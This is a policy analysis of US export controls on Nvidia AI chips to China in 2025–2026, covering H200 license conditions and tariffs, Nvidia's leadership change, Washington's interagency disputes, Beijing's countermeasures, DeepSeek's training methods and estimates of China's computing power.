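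The announcement followed Trump's summit with Xi Jinping that autumn and months of lobbying by Huang, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Huang had also lobbied Congress against a bill to give American customers priority over Chinese ones. Amazon and Microsoft, which buy large numbers of Nvidia's chips, reportedly supported that bill, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, publicly attacked the H200 decision in January 2026. These companies have commercial interests too, since they compete with Chinese companies for chips or customers.

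The administration gave the new payment a firmer legal form than the old one. AsiaOne describes it as a tariff on chips that enter the United States before going on to China. The January 2026 tariff exempts chips for several American uses, including data centers, so it applies mostly to chips passing through the country.

TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia would normally have no reason to send chips bound for China through the United States. But under the license rule of the same week, the Bureau of Industry and Security reviews applications case by case only for exports from the United States. Direct shipments from Taiwan to China face a presumption of denial. Nvidia must also have the chips tested in the United States. It therefore has to import them, and it owes the tariff when it does.

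This largely avoids both objections to the H20 payment. The Constitution allows duties on imports, and an importer owes the tariff to customs, not to the agency that considers its license application. But the tariff rests on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security, and it is hard to see how chips that soon leave the country again pose such a threat. Because the chips pass through the United States, they are also now exported from a state. A court that looked at how the arrangement works in practice could therefore call the tariff a disguised export tax, though Nvidia again has little reason to sue.

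The tariff would also raise no money if Nvidia could claim the refund importers often get when they re-export goods, so the government has to deny that refund.

### The license conditions of January 2026

The new rule gives applicants a chance of getting a license for H200-class chips, but it attaches more conditions than any earlier chip license policy. Several of these conditions protect American buyers and have little to do with the Chinese customer.

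The volume cap limits a vendor's exports of a chip to China to half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security counts American shipments from the chip's launch to the date of the application. If Nvidia had shipped 1 million H200s to American customers by then, it could send up to 500,000 to China. The limit is cumulative rather than annual, so a successful older chip starts with a large allowance. The cap applies to each product separately, so AMD gets its own allowance for the MI325X, and the rule sets no limit for all chips together.

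Nvidia must also certify that exports to China won't delay any American order for its advanced chips, and that they won't use foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for Americans. These conditions resemble the bill that Huang had opposed. They are difficult to promise because TSMC makes the H200 and the Blackwell chips with closely related 4-nanometer processes. When Nvidia can't meet demand for Blackwell, a wafer used for H200s could usually have been used to make chips for an American customer instead. The conflict eases as Nvidia's American customers move to Rubin chips, which TSMC makes with a newer process.

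An independent laboratory must confirm that each shipment matches the license application. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial interest in the sale, and it chooses which chips in a batch to test. BIS can revoke a laboratory's qualification at any time and for any reason, and the exporter then loses case-by-case review until it finds another laboratory. The test would catch a vendor that shipped faster chips under the H200's name, but it doesn't show how the buyer uses the chips.

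BIS relies on information from the customer for that. The exporter must describe the buyer's physical security and how the buyer screens people who use the chips over a network. Military users and companies on the Entity List may not get remote access. The exporter must also submit a list of intended remote users located or headquartered in China or seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

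This works for an internet company that uses the chips for its own products. But a public cloud such as Alibaba's has many Chinese customers and keeps adding new ones, so a list drawn up before the chips arrive will soon be out of date. The list also contains only what the buyer chooses to disclose. BIS says it will check applicants' statements, but its officers need the Chinese government's cooperation to inspect a data center in China.

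A less noticed condition bars a buyer that rents out computing power from transferring the weights of a model trained on the licensed chips to any user the license doesn't name, unless BIS agrees. Alibaba runs a cloud and publishes the weights of many of its models for anyone to download. Read literally, the condition would require Alibaba to ask BIS before publishing a model it trained on licensed H200s. It is hard to imagine BIS enforcing this, because once the weights are online, it could only refuse the company further licenses.

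BIS expected the rule to add 100 applications a year and 28.3 hours of paperwork in total, or about 17 minutes per application. That estimate is unrealistically low for an application that includes supply data, laboratory arrangements, security descriptions and a list of remote users.

### What Nvidia sold and why it stopped

The US government approved ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy Nvidia's H200 chips. In the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H200) to China, AsiaOne reports. This was about 40 times its licensed H20 sales in 2025, but only about 2 percent of its revenue for the quarter, which Xinhua put at $115.8 billion.

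Reuters reported in December 2025 that an H200 would cost Chinese buyers about $27,000. At that price:

$2.4 billion ÷ $27,000 ≈ 89,000 chips

This fits another Reuters finding, that several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s in recent months. In arithmetic speed, 89,000 H200s equal almost 600,000 H20s. One quarter of licensed sales therefore delivered more than half the computing power of the roughly one million H20s that analysts think Nvidia sold in 2024. If Nvidia paid the tariff on the full sale price, the government received about $600 million.

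Many more chips had not reached their buyers. Reuters reported in November 2026 that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large imports. At $27,000 each, they would be worth $16 billion, almost seven times the quarter's licensed sales. Nvidia may have sold some of them in earlier quarters or not yet booked the revenue, or the reported number may be too high. If it is right, Nvidia must have shipped at least 1.2 million H200s to American customers to stay within the cap.

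Morrison Foerster notes that US export controls treat Hong Kong as part of China. Under those rules, the chips stored there are therefore already in China. On the US side, only the license conditions now govern what happens to them, and the Chinese government decides when they cross the border to the mainland.

On November 17, 2026, Colette Kress, who had become Nvidia's interim chief executive five days earlier, told investors that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter included no such sales. She did not explain the decision or say whether it was permanent.

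Beijing's import restrictions probably explain much of Nvidia's decision to stop selling AI chips to China, since there is little point in shipping more H200s while hundreds of thousands wait in Hong Kong. Politics in Washington gave Nvidia another reason. Harvey Jones, the new chairman of the board, acknowledged that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace," according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Congress was examining Nvidia's dealings with China, and the company could give up 2 percent of its revenue fairly easily. The January rule remains in force, so Nvidia can apply for new licenses if conditions change.

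### The change of leadership at Nvidia

Jensen Huang resigned on November 12, 2026, after 33 years as head of Nvidia. For export controls, the important question is his connection to Alice Huang, the former chief executive of Megaspeed, who is not related to him. *What we know after Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia's CEO* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) cites a New York Times report that US intelligence agencies had discovered a close relationship between the two and determined that she was passing information to Beijing. Other reports about his conduct, unrelated to export controls, appeared shortly before he resigned. Nvidia's announcement did not address the relationship or any of the reports.

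The spying allegation remains unproven. Attorney General Todd Blanche said on the day of the resignation that the Justice Department had not concluded whether Alice Huang was a spy, according to ABC News' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025* (2026). Beijing rejects the claim. According to Trump, Jensen Huang said he had not known of any such suspicion. Nvidia said it had "no reason to believe" the matter had compromised national security or its own secrets, but it opened an internal inquiry. Trump said the FBI was also investigating.

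Even without espionage, a close relationship between a vendor's chief executive and the head of a large customer is a compliance problem, because employees who are supposed to question the customer's ownership may hesitate to do so. Megaspeed's ownership needed questioning. By November 2023, corporate records no longer listed Alice Huang as a director, and her shares had gone to a company owned by a Singaporean businessman, James Tan. Yet when Singapore's government investigated Megaspeed in 2025, it identified her as the company's chief executive, chairperson and one of its key controllers. Megaspeed says she left that August.

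It is unclear whether the relationship affected any of Nvidia's decisions. The company put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, while Huang was still in charge, which counts somewhat against the idea that he protected it. According to ABC News, the Times also suggested that US officials believed Alice Huang had been recruited to influence Nvidia to make its advanced chips more available to China. But Nvidia had billions of dollars at stake and would probably have lobbied for that under any chief executive.

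On November 17 Nvidia announced a National Security and Export Control Oversight Committee. Three board members will meet at least once a quarter and work with outside experts (Associated Press, *Nvidia establishes committee to oversee national security after Jensen Huang's departure*, 2026). Nvidia's existing trade compliance team will report to the committee (Bonifacic, *NVIDIA Establishes Export Control Committee Following Jensen Huang Resignation*, 2026). The board also said it didn't intend to bring Huang back (Barua, *Nvidia board rules out Jensen Huang's return*, 2026).

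The reporting line is probably the most useful part of this. Compliance staff who can go to the board have some protection against executives who want to lift their holds, as prosecutors say happened at Supermicro. But Liaw, one of the accused there, sat on the board. Much also depends on what the committee learns between meetings, because Megaspeed made most of its purchases within six weeks, and a committee that met quarterly could have missed them.

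### The dispute between Commerce and Treasury

The scandal also exposed a quarrel inside the Trump administration. When the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the remote access rule in November 2026, it announced in a press release that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule. Agencies often draft rules together, but they rarely announce that another agency wrote them. The statement let Commerce distance itself from a rule that was bound to annoy Beijing and several Southeast Asian governments. It also supported the impression that other departments had lost patience with Commerce.

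*Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the Huang scandal. The scandal may well have determined the timing, but at least some of the content was older. Morrison Foerster writes that people had generally expected some of the changes, and BIS had been due to replace the AI Diffusion Rule since May 2025.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent criticized Commerce in a television interview on November 13, saying that Treasury, State, Defense and the US Trade Representative had wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List for months, according to Associated Press' *Bessent blames Commerce's Lutnick for not restricting Nvidia chip exports to China* (2026). If Treasury had taken part in the interagency committee's vote, the departments in favor would have had three of the five votes, enough to add Megaspeed over Commerce's objection. Bessent's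 account therefore suggests that the committee never voted, or that Commerce's control over the process mattered more than the formal rules.

Bessent also said Trump had made it "very clear" that China should not receive any Nvidia chips above the H100. This seems to conflict with Trump's decision to allow the H200, which has better memory than the H100. Perhaps Bessent meant the Blackwell chips that Megaspeed had been importing.

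Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, cite anonymous officials who say that Bessent confronted Lutnick in the White House Situation Room two days after the midterm elections and asked why Megaspeed was not on the Entity List. The officials also say that Lutnick had spent a year undoing other officials' efforts against the company because he feared escalating the trade war with China. A Commerce spokesperson denied that the conversation took place. The reporters also reviewed the Federal Register, which is easier to check than the officials' accounts, and found that Commerce had not added any company to the Entity List in more than a year.

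A similar dispute concerns BIS's investigation of Megaspeed. The New York Times reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, abruptly stopped it after Nvidia intervened. Catalini and Rugaber report in *NVIDIA SCANDAL SPARKS TRUMP CABINET SPLIT* that a person familiar with the investigation denied that Nvidia had intervened. BIS handed the case to the Justice Department, so both accounts could refer to the same event. Officials' emails and calendars would be better evidence than more anonymous statements.

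Trump said he understood both positions and suggested that Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China, the Associated Press reported. This is the best available defense of Lutnick. The president wanted a trade truce, and Lutnick may have believed that sparing Megaspeed would help keep it. But it would also mean that the administration held back an enforcement decision for diplomatic reasons, while the Commerce Department's official texts describe the controls as a security measure.

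Lutnick is due to answer questions about this in the Senate on December 17, 2026. After he backed out of an earlier appearance, the Banking Committee authorized a subpoena in case he failed to appear (Lotz and Pantazi, 2026, *Senate panel authorizes Lutnick subpoena if he skips hearing*). Some lawmakers have raised the possibility of taking responsibility for export controls away from him, while the White House says that Trump has complete confidence in him (Mollman, 2026, *Howard Lutnick’s Nvidia testimony*).

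### Bills in Congress

Congress could take some of these decisions away from the administration. The Associated Press describes Senate proposals to let Congress review chip licenses, to track chips and to make allies match American controls on Chinese chipmakers. The table lists these and other bills on chip sales, none of which has become law.

| Proposal | What it would do | Progress |
|---|---|---|
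| GAIN AI Act | Give American customers priority over buyers in China | Passed the Senate in October 2025 as part of a defense bill, but negotiators dropped it from the final version |
| SAFE Chips Act | Make Commerce refuse licenses for chips better than those China could already buy, for 30 months | Introduced in the Senate in December 2025 |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Let Congress review and block licenses for advanced chips | Approved by a House committee in January 2026; the Senate has a similar proposal |
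| Lawler's remote access bill | Extend export controls to renting chips over a network | Passed the House |
| Chip Security Act | Require location verification for exported chips | Introduced in May 2025 |
| Proposal on allied controls | Make countries such as the Netherlands and Japan match US restrictions on exports to Chinese chipmakers | Proposed in the Senate |

The SAFE Chips Act would affect Nvidia most directly, because its sponsors wrote it to keep the H200 out of China. It would also stop the administration from trading chips for concessions. The bill's supporters see this as an advantage, though the White House presumably disagrees.

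Congressional review might change little. The AI OVERWATCH Act follows the procedure for arms sales, in which the president notifies Congress and both chambers can pass a resolution to stop the deal. The president can veto that resolution, and Congress has never blocked an arms sale this way. Review would still force the administration to disclose who was buying which chips, and vendors might avoid customers whose names would look bad in a notification.

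All unfinished bills lapse when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, and many Republicans also want tighter controls. Trump could still veto a bill that undid his H200 decision, and his opponents would need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override him.

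## How Beijing and Chinese AI developers respond

The Chinese government can also stop a chip sale, because it decides which chips enter the country. It controls exports of minerals that American and allied industries need, and has used this power to bargain over US export controls. Chinese AI developers have learned to do more with the chips they can get.

### Controls on minerals

In July 2023 China announced that exporters would need licenses for gallium and germanium, two metals used in radar, lasers and fiber optics. China produces about 98 percent of the world's raw gallium, according to the US Geological Survey. On December 3, 2024, the day after BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, China in principle banned exports of both metals, antimony and superhard materials to the United States. It also imposed stricter checks on graphite exporters' American customers.

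AI chips consist mostly of silicon, so the ban had little direct effect on Nvidia. American buyers also found ways around it. Reuters reported in July 2025 that the United States had imported 3,834 tons of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico between December and April, about as much as in the previous three years combined. Neither country mines much antimony, so Chinese material was probably reaching the United States through third countries, as Nvidia's chips were reaching China.

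Rare earths, a group of 17 metals, give China more leverage. They go into the strong magnets in missiles, electric cars and chipmaking machines, and China had 91 percent of the world's refining capacity in 2024. Since April 2025, Chinese exporters have needed licenses to ship seven of them abroad, including dysprosium and terbium. On October 9, 2025, ten days after BIS issued its 50 percent rule, China added five more and extended its controls to goods made in other countries.

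The October scheme closely resembled the American one.

| US control | Chinese counterpart in October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Foreign direct product rule for goods made with American technology | License for certain goods made abroad with Chinese rare earth technology |
| License for goods made abroad if American parts exceed a share of their value, usually 25 percent | License for certain goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths make up at least 0.1 percent of their value |
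| End-use controls on factories that make advanced chips | Case-by-case review if the rare earths are for making logic chips of 14 nanometers or below, or advanced memory |
| 50 percent rule for affiliates of listed companies | Refusal in principle for listed companies and subsidiaries they own by half or more |

The 0.1 percent limit would have covered a lot of equipment. A lithography machine that sells for €50 million would have needed a Chinese license if it contained €50,000 worth of rare earth materials. Beijing would have found it hard to check what a Dutch company puts in its machines, but it could have stopped supplying a company that didn't cooperate.

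### The truce

Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on October 30, 2025, before most of the scheme took effect. Trump agreed to halve a 20 percent import duty on Chinese goods, according to Tom's Hardware, and China agreed to suspend the new rare earth measures for a year. The United States suspended the 50 percent rule for the same period. China also suspended its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony.

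The two governments extended their trade truce to January 10, 2027, during Xi's visit to the White House in September 2026, according to Open Magazine's *US-China Extend Trade Truce* (2026). AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that China formally extended its suspension of some export controls on November 9. The suspension covers six notices from 2025, listed in Makhana Mornings' *China extends a limited export-control pause to January 10* (2026), including the October controls on holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium. China still requires licenses for the other seven rare earths under its April 2025 rules, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

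Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, this time with Vladimir Putin. They reached no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026). The US rule on remote access took effect the same day.

China's Commerce Ministry had warned of countermeasures against that rule, but five days after the summit it renewed another concession, the suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports. Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reports that the suspension will last until January 27, 2027. A separate ban on exports to US military users remains in force, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). Beijing apparently valued the truce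 more than responding quickly to the new rule. It renewed both suspensions for only two months, so it can still retaliate early in 2027.

### Why Beijing limits purchases of American chips

In July 2025, about two weeks after Washington promised licenses for the H20, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible security risks in the chip. The regulator cited American proposals to make exported chips report their location. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors or "kill switches", and the regulator published no evidence of any in the H20. The Financial Times reported in August that officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip, partly because they were insulted by Lutnick's remark about making Chinese developers "addicted".

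A more practical reason is that Chinese chips could replace the H20. Huawei's 910C has more than five times the H20's arithmetic speed but 80 percent of its memory speed. The H200 is harder to replace because it beats the 910C on both measures and runs Nvidia's more mature software.

Beijing also held up the H200, but less completely. After Washington opened the way for sales in January 2026, Chinese authorities kept companies from buying the chip for months. In May, US trade representative Jamieson Greer said the purchases were up to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Greer* (2026). In July, Beijing told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that it would approve limited purchases. Buyers had to explain why a Chinese chip would not meet their needs, according to Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026). The total might stay below 200,000 chips, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms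 buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026).

Deliveries were still negligible in the middle of that month (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). By August, ByteDance and Tencent had reportedly received 10,000 H200s each (Moon, 2026, *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips*). Their US licenses allowed up to about 100,000 each, but Beijing required most of these to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). If all ten licensed companies had the same allowance, Washington was willing to let at least five times as many H200s into the mainland as Beijing was.

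The requirement to keep chips outside the mainland may explain why so many ended up in Hong Kong, where 600,000 H200s are reportedly in storage. Running them would take 420 megawatts for the chips alone, and the city is short of land, so it could hardly use them all.

Beijing has good reason to avoid depending on American chips. Huo Jianguo, a former head of a Chinese trade research institute, told the state newspaper Global Times that Washington eases its controls "for a while, then revokes the licenses." The H20 ban of April 2025 fits this description. Keeping Nvidia chips out also creates demand for chips from the Chinese designers Huawei and Cambricon, and gives developers a reason to adapt their software to Chinese hardware.

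Beijing gives up computing power to protect China's chip industry, which partly supports Jensen Huang's argument that American sales slow that industry. However, the analysts Feng cites think Beijing allowed some H200s to ease a shortage of computing power for training frontier models, the use that US controls are most meant to prevent. A sale can therefore help Chinese AI developers now but hurt Chinese chipmakers later. Whether it benefits the United States depends on how much the next few years matter compared with later ones.

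The government has more direct control over data centers that receive state money. Reuters reported in November 2025 that the government had told these data centers to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, while officials would decide case by case on the rest. C4ADS's finding that universities and institutes were buying restricted Nvidia chips suggests that even the public sector doesn't always follow this policy.

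Private companies get subsidies instead. The Financial Times reported that month that some local governments were cutting electricity bills by up to half for large data centers that used Chinese chips. Those chips needed 30 to 50 percent more electricity than Nvidia's for the same output. With a 50 percent discount, even the chips that needed 50 percent more electricity would cost a quarter less to power than Nvidia's would at full price.

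### The cases against Nvidia

China's market regulator, SAMR, has investigated Nvidia over its purchase of Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment. SAMR approved the deal in 2020 on seven conditions, two of them confidential. One public condition requires Nvidia to keep supplying China on fair, reasonable and nondiscriminatory terms, according to EconoTimes' *SAMR Lists Two of Seven Conditions as Confidential in Nvidia’s Mellanox Deal* (2026). US export controls make that condition hard to meet.

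SAMR opened its investigation in December 2024, a week after the US restricted memory exports. On September 15, 2025, during trade talks in Madrid, it announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken antitrust law. Fox Business' *China says Nvidia violated antitrust law* reports that the regulator didn't elaborate on the violations. A fine could reach 10 percent of a year's revenue, according to Caixin Global (2025). If SAMR counted only the $17.1 billion Nvidia billed in China in fiscal 2025, the maximum fine would be $1.7 billion.

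The timing suggests that Beijing wanted something to bargain with. Just before the Madrid talks, it had also opened investigations into American analog chips and into US measures against its chip industry, PBS reported. That same week, it dropped a case against Google, according to PYMNTS. Beijing's accusation that Nvidia broke an agreement that includes a promise to supply China is also odd, because Beijing was telling Chinese companies to stop buying one of Nvidia's chips.

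On November 1, 2025, the White House said that China would end its investigations of American chip companies as part of the truce. Trivium China's *US says China will drop antitrust probes into US chip companies* (2025) questioned whether Beijing was doing so.

The conditions now also cause trouble for Nvidia in Washington. John Moolenaar said Nvidia's top lawyer told his committee on December 2, 2026, about a separate agreement, in which Nvidia promised not to move "key technology back to the United States." Moolenaar did not identify the technology. Once the 2020 conditions have been in effect for six years, Nvidia can ask SAMR to lift them, but SAMR decides whether to do so.

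### How DeepSeek trained on the H800

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* of December 2024 describes the best-documented adaptation to the controls by a developer. DeepSeek trained the model on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia had made for China with slower chip-to-chip links.

DeepSeek-V3 is a "mixture of experts" model with 671 billion weights, but it uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks, called experts, and a router picks eight of them for each token. This saves a lot of arithmetic, but the experts are spread across chips in up to eight machines, so the chips must constantly send tokens to one another.

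DeepSeek reduced this traffic in two ways. It allowed each token to go to at most four machines, and it sent tokens as 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. A token is a list of 7,168 numbers at this stage, and a byte has 8 bits, so the most data that one token can send in one layer fell by three quarters:

8 machines × 7,168 numbers × 2 bytes ≈ 115 kilobytes

4 machines × 7,168 numbers × 1 byte ≈ 29 kilobytes

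DeepSeek also sped up most of the model's multiplications by doing them in 8 bits. Small rounding errors can then add up and spoil the training. To limit this, DeepSeek scaled the numbers in small groups, so that one very large number could not make the rest round to zero, and regularly moved running totals to a more precise format. In tests on smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25 percent of a 16-bit run's.

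Even so, communication took about as long as calculation, so the chips would have spent half their time waiting if they had done one after the other. DeepSeek wrote a schedule, called DualPipe, that splits the work into pieces and sends the data for one piece while the chip calculates another. Sending the data took up 20 of each chip's 132 processing units, or 15 percent, which was worth it to avoid most of the wait.

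Not all of this was a response to US rules. The H800's slower NVLink connects chips inside a machine, but the network between machines was as fast as in many H100 clusters, so an H100 owner would also benefit from sending tokens to fewer machines. According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, DeepSeek's 2025 paper on the model's hardware, the slower NVLink did lead the company to avoid splitting individual layers among chips, a common method that needs very fast links.

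Nvidia apparently also helped DeepSeek. According to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026), US lawmaker Moolenaar cited company records that attribute DeepSeek's results on the H800 to "an optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks and hardware".

### What the $5.6 million covers

DeepSeek reported 2.788 million H800 hours for the whole training run. At an assumed rent of $2 per hour:

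2,788,000 × $2 = $5.576 million

The chips would have needed about 57 days. Developers usually estimate the arithmetic in training as six operations per token for each weight in use. DeepSeek trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations

Over the 2.664 million chip-hours of the main training stage, this averages about 340 trillion operations per second per chip, or 35 percent of the H800's 16-bit speed.

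Meta used 30.8 million H100 hours to train Llama 3.1 405B, released five months earlier, 11 times as many as DeepSeek used. But Llama also uses 11 times as many weights for every token, all 405 billion of them, and both companies trained on about 15 trillion tokens. By the same estimate, Meta's chips also averaged about 340 trillion useful operations per second. DeepSeek therefore needed fewer chip hours almost entirely because its model uses fewer weights per token. Its work on 8-bit arithmetic and communication let it keep up with Meta in useful operations per chip, even though its model required much more traffic between chips and its links were slower.

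The $5.6 million excludes earlier research and test runs, as DeepSeek's report states. It also excludes salaries and data, and is based on a rental price for the chips. Buying the 2,048 chips at roughly $30,000 each would have cost about $61 million, and DeepSeek had other chips. SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that the company had spent well over $500 million on AI chips.

The figure also doesn't cover R1, the reasoning model that made DeepSeek famous in January 2025. DeepSeek later put the cost of R1's extra training, on 512 H800s, at $294,000. The cost was that low only because R1 started from the finished V3.

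### The hardware behind later models

Chinese developers still mostly train on Nvidia chips but increasingly run their models on Chinese ones. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train V3's successor on Huawei's Ascend chips, with Huawei engineers on site, but returned to Nvidia for training after repeated failures. In February 2026, a US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its upcoming model on Blackwell chips, which it could not legally have imported.

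DeepSeek released a preview of that model, V4, in April 2026 and adapted it to run on Ascend chips. It said a shortage of high-end computing power also limited how much it could run the larger version for customers, and that it expected to lower the price considerably once Huawei's next systems were available in quantity.

Other developers have obtained computing power in other ways. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2, on which it based its early 2026 models, on H800s. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centers, according to the Financial Times. Zhipu announced in January 2026 that it had trained an image model, GLM-Image, entirely on Ascend chips. For GLM-5, its much larger language model from February 2026, it emphasized running the model on Chinese chips.

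Huawei has shown that its chips can train a large language model. In May 2025 it reported training Pangu Ultra MoE, which uses 39 billion weights per token, on 6,000 Ascend chips at 1.46 million tokens per second. At that speed, training on the 14.8 trillion tokens that DeepSeek used would take about 117 days. DeepSeek took 54 days with a third as many chips, all H800s. Each H800 therefore did roughly the work of six Ascends, partly because DeepSeek used 8-bit arithmetic. Huawei has since produced faster chips.

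Running models is easier to move to Chinese hardware than training them, because a single request needs far fewer chips. According to Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), Huawei and a branch of China Mobile tested Ascend hardware on a live network in June 2026 with long inputs, a task that suits the H200's fast memory. Chen Jing of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute told the newspaper that existing H20s and H200s could keep Chinese companies' operations going for another six to 12 months. He expected more trouble when they need larger clusters to train their next flagship models.

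### Huawei's systems of many weaker chips

Huawei compensates for slower chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910Cs so closely that software can treat them almost as one machine. In April 2025, SemiAnalysis compared it with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a similar system that joins 72 Blackwell chips.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 |
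| 16-bit operations per second | 300,000 trillion | 180,000 trillion |
| Power | 559 kilowatts | 145 kilowatts |
| Operations per second per watt | 0.54 trillion | 1.24 trillion |

Huawei's system is 1.7 times as fast as Nvidia's but draws 3.9 times as much power, so it uses 2.3 times as much electricity per operation. Part of the difference comes from how the chips are connected. Nvidia fits its system into one rack and uses copper cables, while Huawei's fills 16 racks and needs thousands of optical transceivers, which use far more power.

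The CloudMatrix's extra power use is a minor drawback. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, powering one costs about $390,000 a year, compared with about $170,000 for enough Nvidia systems to match its speed. The extra $220,000 a year is less than 3 percent of the system's price, which the Financial Times put at about $8 million. Electricity supply will also limit Huawei far less than chip supply. The 600,000 910Cs it planned to make in 2026 would draw about 0.9 gigawatts in such systems, and China has been adding hundreds of gigawatts of generating capacity a year.

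Reliability is a bigger problem. If a chip fails on average once in five years, a cluster of 10,000 has a failure about every four and a half hours, and one of 30,000 about every hour and a half. Each failure can interrupt a training run, so a developer who needs three times as many chips also has to recover from failures three times as often.

In September 2025, Huawei announced a larger system, the Atlas 950, which joins 8,192 of its newer chips and was due in late 2026. Huawei gives its speed as 8 million trillion 8-bit operations per second, which equals the combined speed of about 1,800 Nvidia B200s. Joining so many chips makes them more useful for large models, but it also uses up Huawei's supply quickly.

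### Which gains make up for a shortage of chips

An efficiency gain that everyone can use doesn't narrow the gap between two developers. Suppose an American company has 100,000 chips and a Chinese one has 10,000. If both switch to a mixture-of-experts design that needs a tenth of the computation, each can train a model ten times as demanding, but the American company still has ten times the capacity. DeepSeek published its main methods, so its American competitors could adopt them within months.

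Exchanging data while the chips calculate, by contrast, helps most where the links are slowest. Suppose a job takes an hour of calculation, plus 54 minutes of data exchange on an H800 or 24 minutes on an H100. Done one after the other, the two steps take 114 minutes on the H800 and 84 on the H100. If the exchange happens entirely during the calculation, both chips finish in an hour. No comparable technique can make up for a lack of arithmetic speed, which BIS has restricted since October 2023.

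Training on the outputs of a competitor's model, called distillation, also mostly helps companies that are behind, because it saves them some of the computing power the leader needed. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, which they could use to train their own. Anthropic competes with these companies and supports strict chip controls, so it has an interest in making the accusation, but the technique is well established.

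General gains still matter if the aim is to deny China a particular capability. If a weapons laboratory needs a model as good as V3, it doesn't matter that American companies have better ones. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips and published the weights, so the laboratory can now download the model and run it on a few servers.

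## How much computing power the controls have kept from China

The controls are meant to leave Chinese developers with less computing power than they would otherwise have had. The size of the loss is hard to estimate because nobody can observe what would have happened if Nvidia had kept selling its best chips to China. Chinese companies would have owned far more H100s, but they would also have smuggled nothing, rented less computing power abroad and bought fewer chips from Huawei. The number of blocked sales therefore overstates the loss. The amount of computing power Chinese developers actually have access to is also uncertain, because smugglers don't report their sales and cloud companies don't disclose how much they rent to Chinese customers.

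Most researchers measure computing power in H100 equivalents. They divide a chip's speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's, which is the same as dividing its TPP by 15,832. An H20 counts as 0.15 of an H100 and a B200 as about 2.3. The unit leaves out memory and software, so it undervalues the H20 for running models and probably overvalues Huawei's chips. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, DeepSeek researchers concluded that a Huawei 910C performs 60 percent as well as an H100, although its rated speed is about 79 percent of the H100's.

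### Estimates of the national total

Epoch AI, a research group, uses company accounts and analysts' estimates to work out how much AI computing power chip companies have sold and who bought it. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share of the world's AI computing power at just over 5 percent at the end of 2025. The world total was about 20 million H100 equivalents, of which Chinese companies had a little over 1 million and Google alone had about 5 million.

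That count left out smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) has a median estimate of 660,000 H100 equivalents smuggled through 2025, which would raise the Chinese total by more than half.

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates China's total computing power at 2.8 million H100 equivalents, about a seventh of the world total, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Chips rented abroad account for 1.03 million of this, Chinese-made chips for 0.9 million, legal imports for about 0.46 million and smuggled chips for about 0.45 million.

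Two checks support the total, though neither is strong. A second ChinaTalk article estimated how much computing power China's AI companies need for their workloads and also got about 2.8 million. Its author hadn't seen the first result, but he admitted to a lot of guessing and warned that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to match. The other check is a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration that put China's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If that refers to 16-bit arithmetic, as Chinese official figures usually do, it equals about 1.6 million H100s. This is between ChinaTalk's figures for chips inside China, which are 1.4 million without smuggled chips and 1.8 million with them.

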